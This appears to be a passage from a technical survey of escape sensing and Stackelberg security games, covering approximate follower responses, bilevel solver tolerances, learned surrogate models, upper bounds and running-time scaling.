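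If the follower's current plan senses neither of two targets, swapping them can't help the leader, because the follower can keep the same plan. An ordering worth 15.96 to the leader probably has at least 32 unsensed targets, since the average target is worth one half and the follower prefers valuable ones. About 500 of the 2,775 swaps therefore can't improve the ordering, and SA could skip both the greedy plan and the exact solve for each of them.

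Johnson and colleagues also found an improvement that takes no extra running time. Instead of drawing each change independently, they went through all the possible changes in random order before repeating any. On the 500-point network, this helped almost as much as doubling the running time. They also found that a good starting solution can help, especially one that uses structure annealing would be slow to discover. For networks of points in a square, they started from a split along a straight line, which let them begin at a much lower temperature and made some runs up to five times as fast. The leader's search could similarly start by placing close together the targets that the same sensors can sense, so that each sensor misses several while it recharges.

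## What goes wrong if the follower's response is only approximated?

In the four-target game, a search that scores orderings with greedy follower plans alone usually returns an ordering that leaves the leader with nothing. Such a search could try many more orderings than one that uses exact plans. By the previous section's estimates, exact solves take about half of SA's running time, and a greedy plan takes about a tenth as long to compute as an exact one.

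Let V(x) be the leader's payoff when the follower best responds to the leader's strategy x. In a constant-sum game, the follower's best response is also the reply that leaves the leader the least. A valid reply that falls short of the follower's optimum by e therefore gives the leader V(x) + e, where e is never negative. A constant e would not change how strategies rank, but e varies between strategies, so a search that maximises V(x) + e favours strategies with a large e as well as those with a large V(x).

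In the four-target game, targets a, b, c and d are worth 5, 4, 3 and 2. Sensor 1 can sense a, b and c, and sensor 2 can sense a and d, but neither can sense two targets that are next to each other in the leader's order. If the order is b, a, c, d, the greedy heuristic assigns a to sensor 1 half the time. Then b and c both escape, and the leader appears to keep 7. The exact reply assigns a and d to sensor 2 and b and c to sensor 1, which leaves the leader with 0. The best order is c, b, a, d, which is worth 4, but its greedy estimate is only 4 or 5, so a search that uses the heuristic can choose the worthless order instead.

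Working through all 24 orderings by hand shows that four of them (b, a, c, d and c, a, b, d, and the reverse of each) score 7 half the time but are truly worth 0. No other ordering ever scores more than 5. A search that tries every ordering with one greedy plan each will therefore return one of these four 15 times out of 16, avoiding them only when all four random choices go the other way. Picking an ordering at random would give the leader 1.92 on average. A more thorough search gives worse results because it is more likely to find one of the four.

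Running the greedy heuristic several times and keeping the lowest value would help, since every valid follower plan gives an upper limit on the leader's true payoff. In this small game, the lower of the two possible greedy values is always exact, so the order b, a, c, d would still appear to be worth 7 after five runs with probability 1/32. In larger games, even the lowest greedy value may not be exact. SA also uses greedy plans, but only to choose which neighbours to solve exactly.

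Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms for bilevel problems have described the same effect. In *Test Problem Construction for Single-Objective Bilevel Optimization*, Sinha, Malo and Deb (2014) designed test problems in which the two levels either conflict or cooperate. In SMD2, where they conflict, the leader minimises a function whose true optimum is 0. The follower's objective includes the square of a variable, which is smallest at 0, and the leader's objective subtracts the same square. If the follower's search stops at 0.1 instead of 0, the leader's score at the optimum becomes −0.01, which is better than any valid solution. An algorithm that always keeps its best solution so far would then keep this erroneous one.

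Their cooperative problem SMD3 has a harder follower problem with many local optima, yet they consider it easier to solve. In SMD3, a poor follower reply makes the leader's strategy look worse than it is. Once the algorithm solves the follower's problem properly for a similar leader strategy, the new solution scores better and replaces the old one. Escape sensing games are entirely conflicting, so this self-correction never happens in them.

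### Nearly optimal replies in general-sum games

In a constant-sum game, a reply within 0.01 of the follower's optimum puts the leader's payoff within 0.01 of its true value. This bound does not hold in general-sum games. Suppose the follower has one plan worth 10,000 and another worth 9,999.5, and the leader gets 50 from the first and −1,000 from the second. A solver that stops within 0.01% of the optimum may return either plan. If it returns the second, the follower loses only 0.5, but the leader's computed payoff is wrong by 1,050. The leader's payoffs in this example are arbitrary, so the error could be of any size and in either direction.

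Security games are prone to this because a good leader strategy tends to make several attacks almost equally attractive to the follower. In the four-target patrol game at the start, every attack is worth 0 to the follower at the equilibrium coverage, while the leader's payoff ranges from −0.50 to −4.67 depending on the target attacked. A tiny shift in coverage makes one attack strictly best for the follower, but an approximate response could still be any of the four.

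Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, show that very small numerical tolerances can cause the same trouble. Their follower chooses y₁, …, y_n, with y₁ + y_n = 1/2 and each y_i² ≤ y_i+1, and wants y₁ to be large. The chain of squares means that y_n can never be exactly 0, but with n = 6 it can be as small as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The follower also chooses two more numbers, p between 0 and x₁ and q between −x₂ and x₂, and pays a penalty of

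y_n (x₁ + x₂ − p − q).

Because y_n is positive, the follower's only best response is to set p = x₁ and q = x₂. With this response, the leader's payoff of x₁ − 2p + q equals x₂ − x₁, so the leader should make x₁ small and x₂ large.

A solver that allows the nonlinear constraints to be violated by 10⁻⁸ will accept y_n = 0. The penalty then disappears, and p and q can take any value in their ranges. If ties are broken in the leader's favour, the follower picks p = 0 and q = x₂, and the leader seems to get x₁ + x₂. If x₁ and x₂ must lie between 1 and 100, the computed solution sets both to 100 for an apparent payoff of 200, but the true payoff there is 0. The true optimum is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100, with a payoff of 99. Breaking ties against the leader does not help, because the leader then sets both to 1, where the true payoff is also 0.

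This example has only eight follower variables, and the follower's best response is always unique. A stricter tolerance would not solve the problem in general, because adding a few more variables to the chain would bring it back. Beck and colleagues trace the problem to the nonlinear constraints. They prove that if both levels are linear and all variables are continuous, a slightly inaccurate solution lies close to a genuine one, at a distance proportional to the tolerance, under mild conditions on the solver's output. The proof does not cover followers with integer variables. For nonlinear problems, Beck and colleagues advise checking solutions after computing them, and the example with plans worth 10,000 and 9,999.5 suggests doing the same for integer programs in general-sum games.

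Another approach is to plan for an imprecise follower from the start. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) defines a *near-optimal set*, which contains every reply within δ of the follower's best value. The leader must choose a strategy whose constraints hold for every reply in that set. In the paper's example, the leader wants the smallest x ≥ 0 for which the follower's reply is at least 1 − x/10, and the follower picks the largest number up to 1 + x/10. Against an exact follower, x = 0 works, because the reply is 1. If the follower may fall short by δ = 0.1, the reply could be 0.9, which breaks the leader's constraint. The leader then needs x = 0.5, where the worst reply in the set, 0.95, exactly meets the constraint.

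A stricter version protects the leader's payoff as well as its constraints. When δ = 0, this version becomes the weak Stackelberg problem, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader. A leader in an escape sensing game doesn't need this protection, because an imprecise follower can only raise the leader's payoff above the exact score.

### What a guaranteed approximation would cost

Approximate replies are safer if they are always reasonably good. Let C(σ) be the most the follower can capture against ordering σ, and let G(σ) be what the approximate reply captures. Suppose G(σ) is always at least a fraction α of C(σ). If σ̂ is the ordering that minimises G and σ* the one that minimises C, then

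C(σ̂) ≤ G(σ̂)/α ≤ G(σ*)/α ≤ C(σ*)/α.

The leader's loss is therefore at most 1/α times the smallest possible loss. This assumes that the outer search finds the true minimum of G, which a heuristic may not do.

For the greedy heuristic, α is one third. The proof charges each target in the follower's best plan to a target in the greedy plan that is worth at least as much:

- If the greedy plan also senses the target, charge it to itself.
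- If not, the sensor that takes it in the best plan must have been unavailable when the greedy heuristic reached it. That sensor had already taken another target within τ positions, and that one was worth at least as much because the heuristic goes in order of value. Charge the missed target to it.

A greedy target can receive at most three charges. One may come from the target itself. The others come from targets within τ positions of it that the same sensor takes in the best plan. There can be at most two of these, one on each side, because targets taken by the same sensor must be more than τ positions apart. The greedy plan therefore captures at least a third of what the best plan captures, whichever rule it uses to choose among available sensors.

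The fraction can't be improved. Suppose target d is removed and the remaining targets are in the order b, a, c, with almost equal values but a worth slightly more. If the heuristic gives a to sensor 1, it captures only a, while the best plan captures all three.

A factor-of-three guarantee is too weak to be useful in most of the test games. In the four-target game, the smallest possible loss is 10 out of a total of 14, so the guarantee allows a loss of 30, which is more than the total. With 75 targets and ten sensors in the default setting, the targets are worth about 37.5 in total and the leader loses about 21.5 with SA's orderings, so three times the loss also exceeds the total. The guarantee is informative only when the follower can capture less than a third of the total value.

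A more accurate reply would reduce the harm to the leader. If the smallest possible loss were 20 and a reply always captured at least 95% of what the best one would, the leader would lose at most about 21.1. Similarly, if a solver stops early but every reply is within a fixed amount ε of the best, the chosen ordering is within ε of the optimum, again assuming a perfect outer search. By the earlier estimate, Gurobi's 0.01% tolerance amounts to less than 0.002 in the games with 75 targets, which is negligible.

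### Learned replacements for the follower

A trained model can predict the result of the follower's problem without solving it. Pujara and Sinha describe evolutionary methods that solve the follower's problem for a few leader strategies, fit an approximation to the results, and refit it locally as the search moves. The approximation may predict either the follower's reply or only the follower's optimal value. In a constant-sum game, that value is enough to calculate the leader's payoff, but in a general-sum game the payoff also depends on which reply the follower chooses.

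*Neur2BiLO* (Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues, 2024) trains the model in advance so that it can serve many similar problems. The method samples leader decisions, solves the follower's problem exactly for each, and trains a neural network on the results. The network uses the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so linear constraints and binary variables can represent it exactly. A MILP solver can then search for the leader decision with the best prediction. Finally, the method solves the follower's problem exactly for that one decision. In a general-sum game this takes two solves, one to find the follower's optimal value and another to find which of the replies that reach it is best for the leader.

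One version of the method predicts the leader's payoff directly. The other predicts the follower's optimal value and keeps the follower's variables and constraints in the program. Both versions were tested on *knapsack interdiction*, in which the leader removes up to a set number of items and the follower packs the most valuable selection of the rest that fits a weight limit. As in an escape sensing game, the players' interests are opposed and the follower's problem is NP-hard. The table gives the average error relative to the best known solution.

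| Method | 18–30 items: error | Seconds | 100 items: error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact branch-and-cut, one-hour limit | 0% | 95 | 7.64% | 3,600 |
| Network predicting the follower's value | 1.86% | 1.06 | 0.66% | 28.8 |
| Network predicting the leader's payoff | 1.86% | 0.91 | 0.66% | 27.2 |
| Greedy estimate of the follower's value | 7.21% | 0.47 | 0.05% | 31.1 |

Collecting the data and training the network usually took less than an hour in total. An exact solver is clearly worth the wait on the small problems, but with 100 items it runs out of time and every approximation does better. The greedy estimate, which packs items in order of value per unit of weight and involves no learning, did best at that size. It also had the worst result, an average error of 64% on problems with 18 items where the leader could remove 14. That left the follower only four items to choose from,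 so one bad choice could matter a lot. The networks' worst average error was 14%.

The approach also worked on a network security problem, in which the leader protects nodes and the follower attacks them. With 500 nodes, the neural network that predicts the leader's payoff had an average error of 0.45% after about a second, compared with 2.47% for branch-and-cut after an hour. With 25 nodes or fewer, branch-and-cut was more accurate.

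Dumouchelle and colleagues also bound the error. If a network's prediction of the leader's payoff is never wrong by more than α (here an amount, not a fraction), the chosen decision is within 2α of the optimum. In the worst case, the network underrates the best decision by α and overrates another by α. For the version that predicts the follower's value, when the two sides have opposite interests, the bound is

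(1 + λ)α + (1 + 1/λ)Δ,

where Δ is the largest gap between neighbouring values the follower can achieve, and λ > 1 is the penalty for contradicting the network's prediction.

Both bounds need the prediction to be accurate for every leader decision, but testing measures accuracy only on a sample. The search then looks for the decision with the best predicted outcome, which may well be one where the network is badly wrong. *Graph4BiLO* (Elrefaei, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this, from a comparison of networks of different depths on knapsack problems with 20 items. The two-layer network had the smallest prediction errors, but its decisions let the follower keep 0.600 on average. A less accurate one-layer network led to better decisions, which held the follower to 0.540.

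Graph4BiLO represents a problem as a graph of variables and constraints, so a single network can handle problems of different sizes. A network trained only on 20-item problems solved 60-item problems in about six seconds and held the follower to 1.61, compared with 3.49 for MibS after an hour. The larger main model was far slower. With 100 items, it added up to 28,896 binary variables to the program and reached the one-hour limit, while Neur2BiLO found a slightly better result in 0.15 seconds. These averages come from only ten problems per size.

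Boehmer and colleagues did not try a learned follower response. Training data would be easy to collect, since a single SA search with 75 targets produces about 127,000 exact follower solutions, compared with the 10,000 that Elrefaei and colleagues used for their main model. Solving the final candidate exactly would be essential, but it would come too late to correct the search. In the four-target game, it would show that b, a, c, d is worth 0 without finding anything better. Solving the best few dozen candidates exactly would be safer than solving only the top one.

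### A true score is still no proof of optimality

Solving the follower's problem exactly gives the value of one ordering. If that value is 16, the leader keeps at least 16 whatever the follower does, so the equilibrium value is at least 16. Another ordering might still be worth 20, and ruling that out requires an upper bound that holds for all orderings.

A single integer program can find the leader's optimum against uncoordinated sensors, which is an upper bound on the leader's optimum against coordinated sensors.

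A cruder bound, which Boehmer and colleagues do not give, needs no solver at all. Split the positions in the channel into τ + 1 groups by taking every (τ + 1)-th position. Any two positions in a group are more than τ apart, so a sensor can take every target in one group that it is able to sense. Now let each sensor pick a group at random. A target that d sensors can sense escapes them all with probability (τ/(τ + 1))^d, wherever the leader has placed it. The follower's best plan must do at least as well as the average of these random plans, so no ordering can be worth more than

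Σ_i v_i (τ/(τ + 1))^(d_i),

where d_i is the number of sensors that can sense target i. In the four-target game this comes to 5/4 + 4/2 + 3/2 + 2/2 = 5.75, compared with a true optimum of 4.

The table compares the two bounds for games with five targets and τ = 2, where the true optimum is known. The last column gives the formula's expected value, derived from how the games were generated.

| Chance that a sensor can sense a target | Follower's sensors | True optimum | Bound from uncoordinated sensors | Bound from random groups (derived) |
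|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.03 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Both bounds are fairly tight when few sensors can sense each target, but they become loose when many can, because coordination then helps the follower most.

For the default games with 75 targets, ten sensors and τ = 5, the random-group bound averages about 26.7. SA's average of 15.96 is therefore at least about 60% of the best possible payoff, and SA_Relax's average of 8.76 is at least about 33%. In the denser games of the same size, the bound is about 15.7 and SA reached 2.26, so the bound gives little information.

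The uncoordinated game would probably give a tighter bound at this size, but nobody has computed its optimum. SA found orderings worth 16.57 on average against uncoordinated sensors in the default setting, but this is not an upper bound because better orderings may exist. Boehmer and colleagues compare it with 15.96 to estimate that coordination lowers the leader's payoff by about 5%. Since both numbers come from a heuristic, the true loss could be larger or smaller. Even if a solver stopped early on the uncoordinated program, its current upper bound would be valid for every ordering, including against coordinated sensors. That bound might be loose, because the program relies on big-M constraints, which tend to make relaxations weak.

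### Deciding before the solver finishes

Bounds on a single ordering can also save time inside the search. As the previous section explained, SA_Relax can draw its random number r first, which turns its acceptance rule into a fixed threshold,

old payoff + T × ln r,

and any follower plan that leaves the leader no more than this rules out the new ordering. The lower limit from the solver's relaxations makes early acceptance possible too.

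Suppose the leader's payoff is at most 15.2 based on the best follower plan found so far, and at least 14.9 based on the relaxations. SA_Relax can reject the new ordering immediately if the threshold is 15.5, and accept it immediately if the threshold is 14.5. The solver has to continue only if the threshold is between 14.9 and 15.2. In each case, the decision is the same as after a complete solve.

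An accepted ordering's exact payoff matters only if a later decision depends on it, and many decisions early in the run do not. No swap in the test games can lower the leader's payoff by more than 2, so SA_Relax accepts the new ordering whatever its payoff whenever T × ln r is below −2. With the published cooling schedule, this should happen on about 32 of the 153 steps in a run. Skipping every solve whose result is never used would avoid about 26 of the 154 solves per run without changing any move.

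## How does running time grow with the number of targets and units?

Skipping unneeded solves saves a fixed share of the work, but the size of game we can solve depends on how fast the work grows. Boehmer and colleagues timed three exact computations: the bilevel program for the whole escape sensing game, the follower's integer program for one ordering, and the leader's integer program against uncoordinated sensors. The times below are averages over 50 random games, except for starred times, which come from a single game. Each sensor can sense each target with probability 0.2 in *sparse* games (the default setting) and 0.5 in *dense* games.

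### The whole game

The bilevel program took the following times in seconds, with a recharging time of τ = 2.

| Targets | Sparse, 2 sensors | Sparse, 3 | Sparse, 5 | Dense, 2 | Dense, 3 | Dense, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 102 | 116 | 140 | 121 | 134 | 155 |
| 8 | 1,501 | 1,760 | 1,814 | 1,841 | 2,151 | 2,832 |
| 9 | 31,358* | 32,541* | 35,376* | 31,358* | 36,181* | 41,999* |

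Going from seven targets to eight, or from eight to nine, multiplies the time by between 12 and 21. Going from two sensors to five never adds more than about 60%. (The two entries of 31,358 seconds are supposed to come from different settings, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

The number of sensors has so little effect on running time here because most of the solver's work is in the leader's half of the program. With nine targets, 72 variables indicate which targets are far enough apart, however many sensors the follower has. Three more sensors add only 27 assignment variables. The solver's initial bound, the total value of all the targets, doesn't depend on the sensors either.

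Running time grows faster than the number of possible orderings. With two sensors in sparse games, the solver takes the equivalent of 5 milliseconds per possible ordering at five targets, 20 at seven, 37 at eight and 86 at nine. If the solver discarded most orderings without examining them, the time per possible ordering would fall as targets were added.

Trying every ordering would be faster. The estimates below use 2 milliseconds per exact follower response, up from the 1.7 milliseconds needed in games with seven targets, because the follower's program gets larger with each target.

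| Targets | Orderings | Trying them all (estimate) | Bilevel program, 3 sensors, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5,040 | 10 seconds | 116 seconds |
| 8 | 40,320 | 81 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 9 | 362,880 | 12 minutes | 9 hours* |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 hours | – |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 22 hours | – |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 11 days | – |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | 5 months | – |

Skipping the reverse of each ordering already scored would halve these estimates. One game with 12 targets would still take more than five days, which is about the limit for a single processor.

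The bilevel solver is therefore a poor baseline for speed. At nine targets it is about 45 times slower than the most naive exact method, so its nine-hour running time reflects this solver and this formulation more than the game itself. In the seven-target test, SA was 24 times faster than the bilevel program, but trying each ordering once and skipping reversals would have taken about as long as SA did. The solver's optimal values are still a valid check on the quality of the heuristics. Enumeration could have extended that check to larger games. Skipping reversals, it would take about five hours for 50 games with nine targets and about two days for 50 games with ten.

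Enumeration can handle more targets in sparse games. A target that no sensor can sense always gets through and only fills a position, so swapping two such targets changes nothing. With two sensors, 64% of targets are of this kind. A game with nine targets, six of which no sensor can sense, has only 9!/6! = 504 different orderings, and scoring them all would take about a second. A game with 15 targets, ten of which no sensor can sense, has 360,360 orderings and would take about 12 minutes. In dense games with five sensors, only 3% of targets are of this kind, so this shortcut rarely helps.

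### One follower response

For a fixed ordering, the follower's integer program took these times in seconds, with τ = 10.

| Targets | Sparse, 5 sensors | Sparse, 10 | Sparse, 20 | Dense, 5 | Dense, 10 | Dense, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.73 | 1.55 | 2.79 | 0.74 | 4.68 | 2.85 |
| 800 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 3.82 | 1.02 | 6.27 | 3.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 2.62 | 5.00 | 1.29 | 6.06 | 4.77 |
| 5,000 | 6.50 | 13.7 | 24.8 | – | – | – |
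| 10,000 | 12.9 | 29.8 | 62.6 | – | – | – |

In sparse games, running time grows almost linearly. With ten sensors, increasing the number of targets from 600 to 10,000, a factor of 16.7, increases the time by a factor of 19. Doubling the number of sensors roughly doubles the time.

Running time also grows with the recharging time τ. With 75 targets and ten sensors, one solve took 0.04 seconds at τ = 2, compared with about 0.107 seconds at τ = 5 in the SA_Relax runs. The window constraints explain all three effects. With n targets and k sensors, they contain k(n − τ)(τ + 1) terms in total. The published sparse times work out to between 14 and 29 microseconds per term in every game from 25 to 10,000 targets, although the number of terms rises from 138 to 2.2 million.

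Such a steady rate suggests that the computer spends most of its time writing, reading and simplifying the program, and very little on branching. If so, the search over orderings could save much of that time by keeping one program in memory and editing it for each ordering instead of rebuilding it. This would work if the program's variables referred to positions instead of targets, because swapping two targets would then change only the values and sensing limits at two positions and leave every window constraint the same. Boehmer and colleagues do not state whether their code already does this, but the steady time per term suggests that it does not.

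### Why extra sensors can make the follower's problem easier

In dense games with 600 targets, running time rises from 0.74 seconds with five sensors to 4.68 with ten, then falls to 2.85 seconds with 20. The program with 20 sensors is twice as large as the one with ten, so its size can't explain the fall.

Dense and sparse games of the same size have the same variables and window constraints and differ only in which assignments are allowed, so comparing them separates the time added by a larger program from the time added by a harder one. With five sensors the times are almost identical (0.73 and 0.74 seconds), and with 20 they are very close (2.79 and 2.85 seconds). The dense games take much longer only with ten sensors, by about three seconds on average, and this extra time is probably spent on actual search.

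When τ is 10, sensing every target in 11 consecutive positions takes 11 different sensors, so 20 are more than enough. In dense games, 20 sensors leave the leader only 0.2 on average, out of a total value of about 300. The solver can stop once it finds a plan that senses every target, because no plan can leave the leader with less than zero. Boehmer and colleagues give the same explanation for the shorter running time.

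Ten sensors can take at most ten targets in any 11 consecutive positions. The follower can therefore sense nearly everything but must let some targets through. The best ones to miss depend on how the recharging times of all ten sensors fit together along the whole ordering. Finding a good plan may still be quick, but proving that no other plan is slightly better can take much longer. With five sensors, more than half of the targets get through whatever the follower does. Each sensor then has many valuable targets to choose from, so a conflict between two sensors is probably easy to resolve with little loss to the follower.

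At 600 targets and ten sensors, the standard deviation is 8.46 seconds, almost twice the average. With a spread this large and no negative running times, a few games must have taken very long and most took less than the average. A typical dense game may well be no slower with ten sensors than with 20. The averages are also uncertain, because at each size those for ten and 20 sensors differ by less than two standard errors. But all three sizes show the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

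The leader's reported average payoff for five sensors is inconsistent with the stated settings. With τ = 10, one sensor can take at most 55 of 600 targets, so five sensors leave at least 325. Even the 325 least valuable targets would be worth about 88 in total, but the reported payoff is 67.8. Either that payoff or one of the settings must be wrong.

### The leader's program against uncoordinated sensors

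The times for the leader's integer program, again in seconds with τ = 2, depend heavily on the number of sensors.

| Setting | Targets | 2 sensors | 3 sensors | 5 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 5 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Sparse | 15 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 6.85 |
| Sparse | 20 | 0.52 | 1.58 | 229 |
| Sparse | 25 | 6.8 | 283 | 22,537* |
| Dense | 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dense | 10 | 4.07 | 90.2 | 293 |
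| Dense | 15 | 482 | 50.4 | 40,296* |
| Dense | 20 | 889 | 9,380* | – |

In sparse games with 25 targets, going from two sensors to five makes the program about 2.5 times as large, but it takes more than 3,000 times as long to solve. The number of targets that at least one sensor can sense is a better guide to running time than the program's size, because only those targets need protection from the ordering. On average, 9 of the 25 targets can be sensed with two sensors, 12 with three and 17 with five.

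Running times on sparse games follow this number fairly closely. Games with about seven such targets took a third to half a second, whether they had 15 targets and three sensors or 20 targets and two sensors. Games with nine or ten took 2 to 7 seconds, games with 12 or 13 took about four minutes, and the single game with 25 targets and five sensors took more than six hours. Dense games with the same number are mostly slower, probably because several sensors can sense each target and the leader has to keep all of them busy at the right moment.

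A few extreme games dominate these averages. For 25 targets and three sensors, the average is 283 seconds and the standard deviation is 1,771. One game of about three and a half hours among 49 quick ones would produce almost exactly that spread and account for about 250 of the 283 seconds. A similar outlier probably explains why dense games with 15 targets took longer with two sensors than with three. Because times vary so widely, the starred entries, which each come from a single game, are weak evidence of a typical time.

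The integer program is clearly faster than enumeration, unlike the bilevel program. With five sensors, it took 0.15 seconds in sparse games and 293 seconds in dense ones. Simulating all 3,628,800 orderings of ten targets would take about 49 minutes at the published rate of 0.81 milliseconds each.

Another exact method might be faster still in dense games. Boehmer and colleagues describe a dynamic program that builds the ordering one target at a time and stores only which targets it has already placed and which sensors took the last few. It needs on the order of n × 2ⁿ × (k + 1)^(τ+2) steps. For 15 targets, five sensors and τ = 2, that is about 640 million steps, which a well-written program might complete in seconds or minutes. The integer program took 11 hours on the one dense game of this size. The dynamic program's number of steps slightly more than doubles with each added target and hardly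 varies between games of the same size, but Boehmer and colleagues report no running times for it.

### The deployment-to-saturation ratio

In classical security games, where the units belong to the leader, the hardest games are also often those with neither too few units nor too many. In *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games*, Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe looked for a single measure of where that middle is. *Deployment* is the number of units the leader has, and *saturation* is the smallest number beyond which another unit would not benefit the leader. They claim that random games are hardest when deployment is half of saturation.

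They tested this on three classes of game:

- In games without scheduling constraints, each unit can protect any one target. Saturation is then the number of targets, as Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe note in *A Study of Phase Transitions in Security Games*.
- In games with schedules, a unit protects several targets at once, as an air marshal does on a tour of several flights. Saturation is the number of units needed to cover every target with certainty.
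- In patrolling games, units travel between targets on a map. Deployment is the longest tour allowed, and saturation is the shortest tour length that lets the units visit every target.

The tests covered eight algorithms, including multiple LPs, DOBSS, ERASER and methods based on branch-and-price. They also covered five ways of solving the underlying linear programs, and a version of the game in which the follower may choose a nearly optimal reply. Each point is an average over 100 random games. The slowest games always had a ratio between 0.48 and 0.54. Because units come in whole numbers, a ratio of exactly one half was not always possible, but running time always peaked at the available ratio closest to one half.

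The games with schedules show why Jain and colleagues measure the number of units against saturation rather than against the number of targets. With 100 targets and two targets per schedule, the games that took longest to solve had 20 units, half of the 40 needed for saturation. With four targets per schedule, the slowest games had ten units, again half of the number needed for saturation. But the number of units in the slowest games fell from 20% of the number of targets to 10%.

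The number of possible placements partly explains the result. Three units can be placed on 15 targets in 455 ways, while seven or eight can be placed in 6,435 ways, the most for any number of units. Multiple LPs and DOBSS have a variable for every placement, so their programs are largest when there are about half as many units as targets. ERASER uses coverage probabilities instead, so its program is the same size for any number of units. With 75 targets, it was still slowest at 37 units, taking 1.8 seconds.

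For a more general explanation, Jain and colleagues turn to *phase transitions*. The standard example is a random logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. As clauses are added, the chance that some assignment satisfies them all drops suddenly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and the hardest formulas occur near that point. Jain and colleagues similarly ask whether the leader in a security game can guarantee a payoff of at least D*, which they set to the median optimal payoff at a ratio of one half. The share of games in which the leader can do so rises steeply around that ratio, and more steeply with 150 targets than with 50.

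This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Jain and colleagues set D* to the median payoff at a ratio of one half. As they acknowledge, half of the games at that ratio must then have the answer "yes", so only the steepness of the rise is a finding. Setting D* to the median payoff at a ratio of 0.3 would presumably have moved the transition to 0.3, so the transition can't explain why the running time peaks at one half. In random formulas, by contrast, the transition occurs at 4.26 without anyone having chosen that value.

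The middle range also matters in practice, because the optimal strategy improves on a simple one far more there than at saturation. Jain and colleagues tested a simple strategy that spreads the units evenly over the targets most attractive to the follower, covering twice as many targets as there are units. With 50 targets, the optimal strategy was better by 5.07 at a ratio of one half, but by only 0.21 at saturation. They also found that earlier comparisons of solvers had mostly used ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, where games are easier, and they published a generator for games at one half.

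### Does the peak stay at one half?

Later results give the claim only mixed support. In *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*, Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues timed several formulations with enough units to protect 25%, 50% and 75% of the targets, though testing the ratio was not their aim. When each unit protects one target, these percentages are the ratio. The table gives total seconds for games with eight follower types, with each row's slowest time in bold.

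| Formulation | Targets | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | 20 | **45.6** | 34.5 | 5.0 |
| ERASER | 30 | **617** | 124 | 14.6 |
| ERASER | 40 | **701** | 456 | 28.5 |
| DOBSS, adapted to coverage | 20 | 35.7 | **47.6** | 20.3 |
| DOBSS, adapted to coverage | 30 | **1,463** | 1,011 | 210 |
| DOBSS, adapted to coverage | 40 | 3,392 | **8,953** | 1,794 |
| MIP-p-S | 20 | 3.4 | 6.7 | **14.4** |
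| MIP-p-S | 30 | 20.9 | 63.3 | **197** |
| MIP-p-S | 40 | 86.4 | **832** | 227 |

The location of the peak depends on the formulation as well as the games. In this experiment, ERASER is slowest with few units, and MIP-p-S is slowest with an intermediate or large number. At 30 targets, MIP-p-S becomes nine times slower as the number of units rises from 25% to 75% of the number of targets, while ERASER becomes 42 times faster. The experiment had five random games per size, so individual entries may be unreliable. It also used a different solver and different payoff ranges from Jain and colleagues, and more follower types than the two or three they mostly used. Any of these differences could move the peak.

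The number of follower types had a larger effect than the number of units. With 40 targets and 20 units, MIP-p-S took 2 seconds for two types, 16 for four and 832 for eight.

Running time also depends on how many targets each unit can protect. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues summarise earlier results by Korzhyk and colleagues for games with one follower type and identical units. A polynomial-time method finds the equilibrium when each unit protects at most two targets, but the problem is NP-hard when each can protect three.

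All these tests used random payoffs, so the peak may be elsewhere in games built from real maps and targets. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) point out in *GUARD* that game-theoretic algorithms are commonly tested on random instances, and they present a tool for building more realistic security games for such comparisons.

In escape sensing games, where the units are the follower's sensors, the available running times do not fit a peak at half of saturation. In dense games with τ = 10, saturation is at least 11 sensors, because fewer could never sense 11 targets in a row. Five sensors are therefore at most 45% of saturation, and games with five showed no sign of being hard. The slow games had ten sensors, which could be as much as 91% of saturation. Only three sensor counts were tested, so the true peak could be anywhere between five and 20 sensors.

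## How do other solvers pair follower responses with an inexact leader search?

Solvers don't always need an integer program to find the follower's reply. They can try every plan if the follower has only a few, and a shortest-path algorithm may be enough if the follower is choosing a route. Some solvers save time by keeping a sample of likely replies or by using one reply to score many leader strategies. Each choice affects running time and the accuracy of the leader's computed payoff.

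### Trying every follower plan

EASG (Evolutionary Algorithm for Stackelberg Games) searches for leader strategies with an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters them at random, and retains the better ones. *Coevolutionary Approach to Sequential Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2022) describes its main steps. Each of the 200 members of the population is a mixed strategy, stored as a list of plans with their probabilities. EASG combines two members by merging their lists and halving the probabilities, then deletes some plans, mostly unlikely ones. It mutates a member by redrawing one of its plans from a random time step onwards. To score a member, it tries every follower plan, picks the one best for the follower, and records the leader's payoff against it.

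These scores are exact, but the number of follower plans grows quickly. In a *Warehouse Game*, a guard and an intruder move through a building at the same time, one room per step. The game ends when the guard catches the intruder, the intruder reaches an unguarded target, or time runs out. If each room has three neighbours and a player may also stay put, the follower has up to 4^m plans over m steps, or about 1,000 for five steps and a million for ten. EASG may check all of these plans for each of 200 leader strategies in each of up to 1,000 generations.

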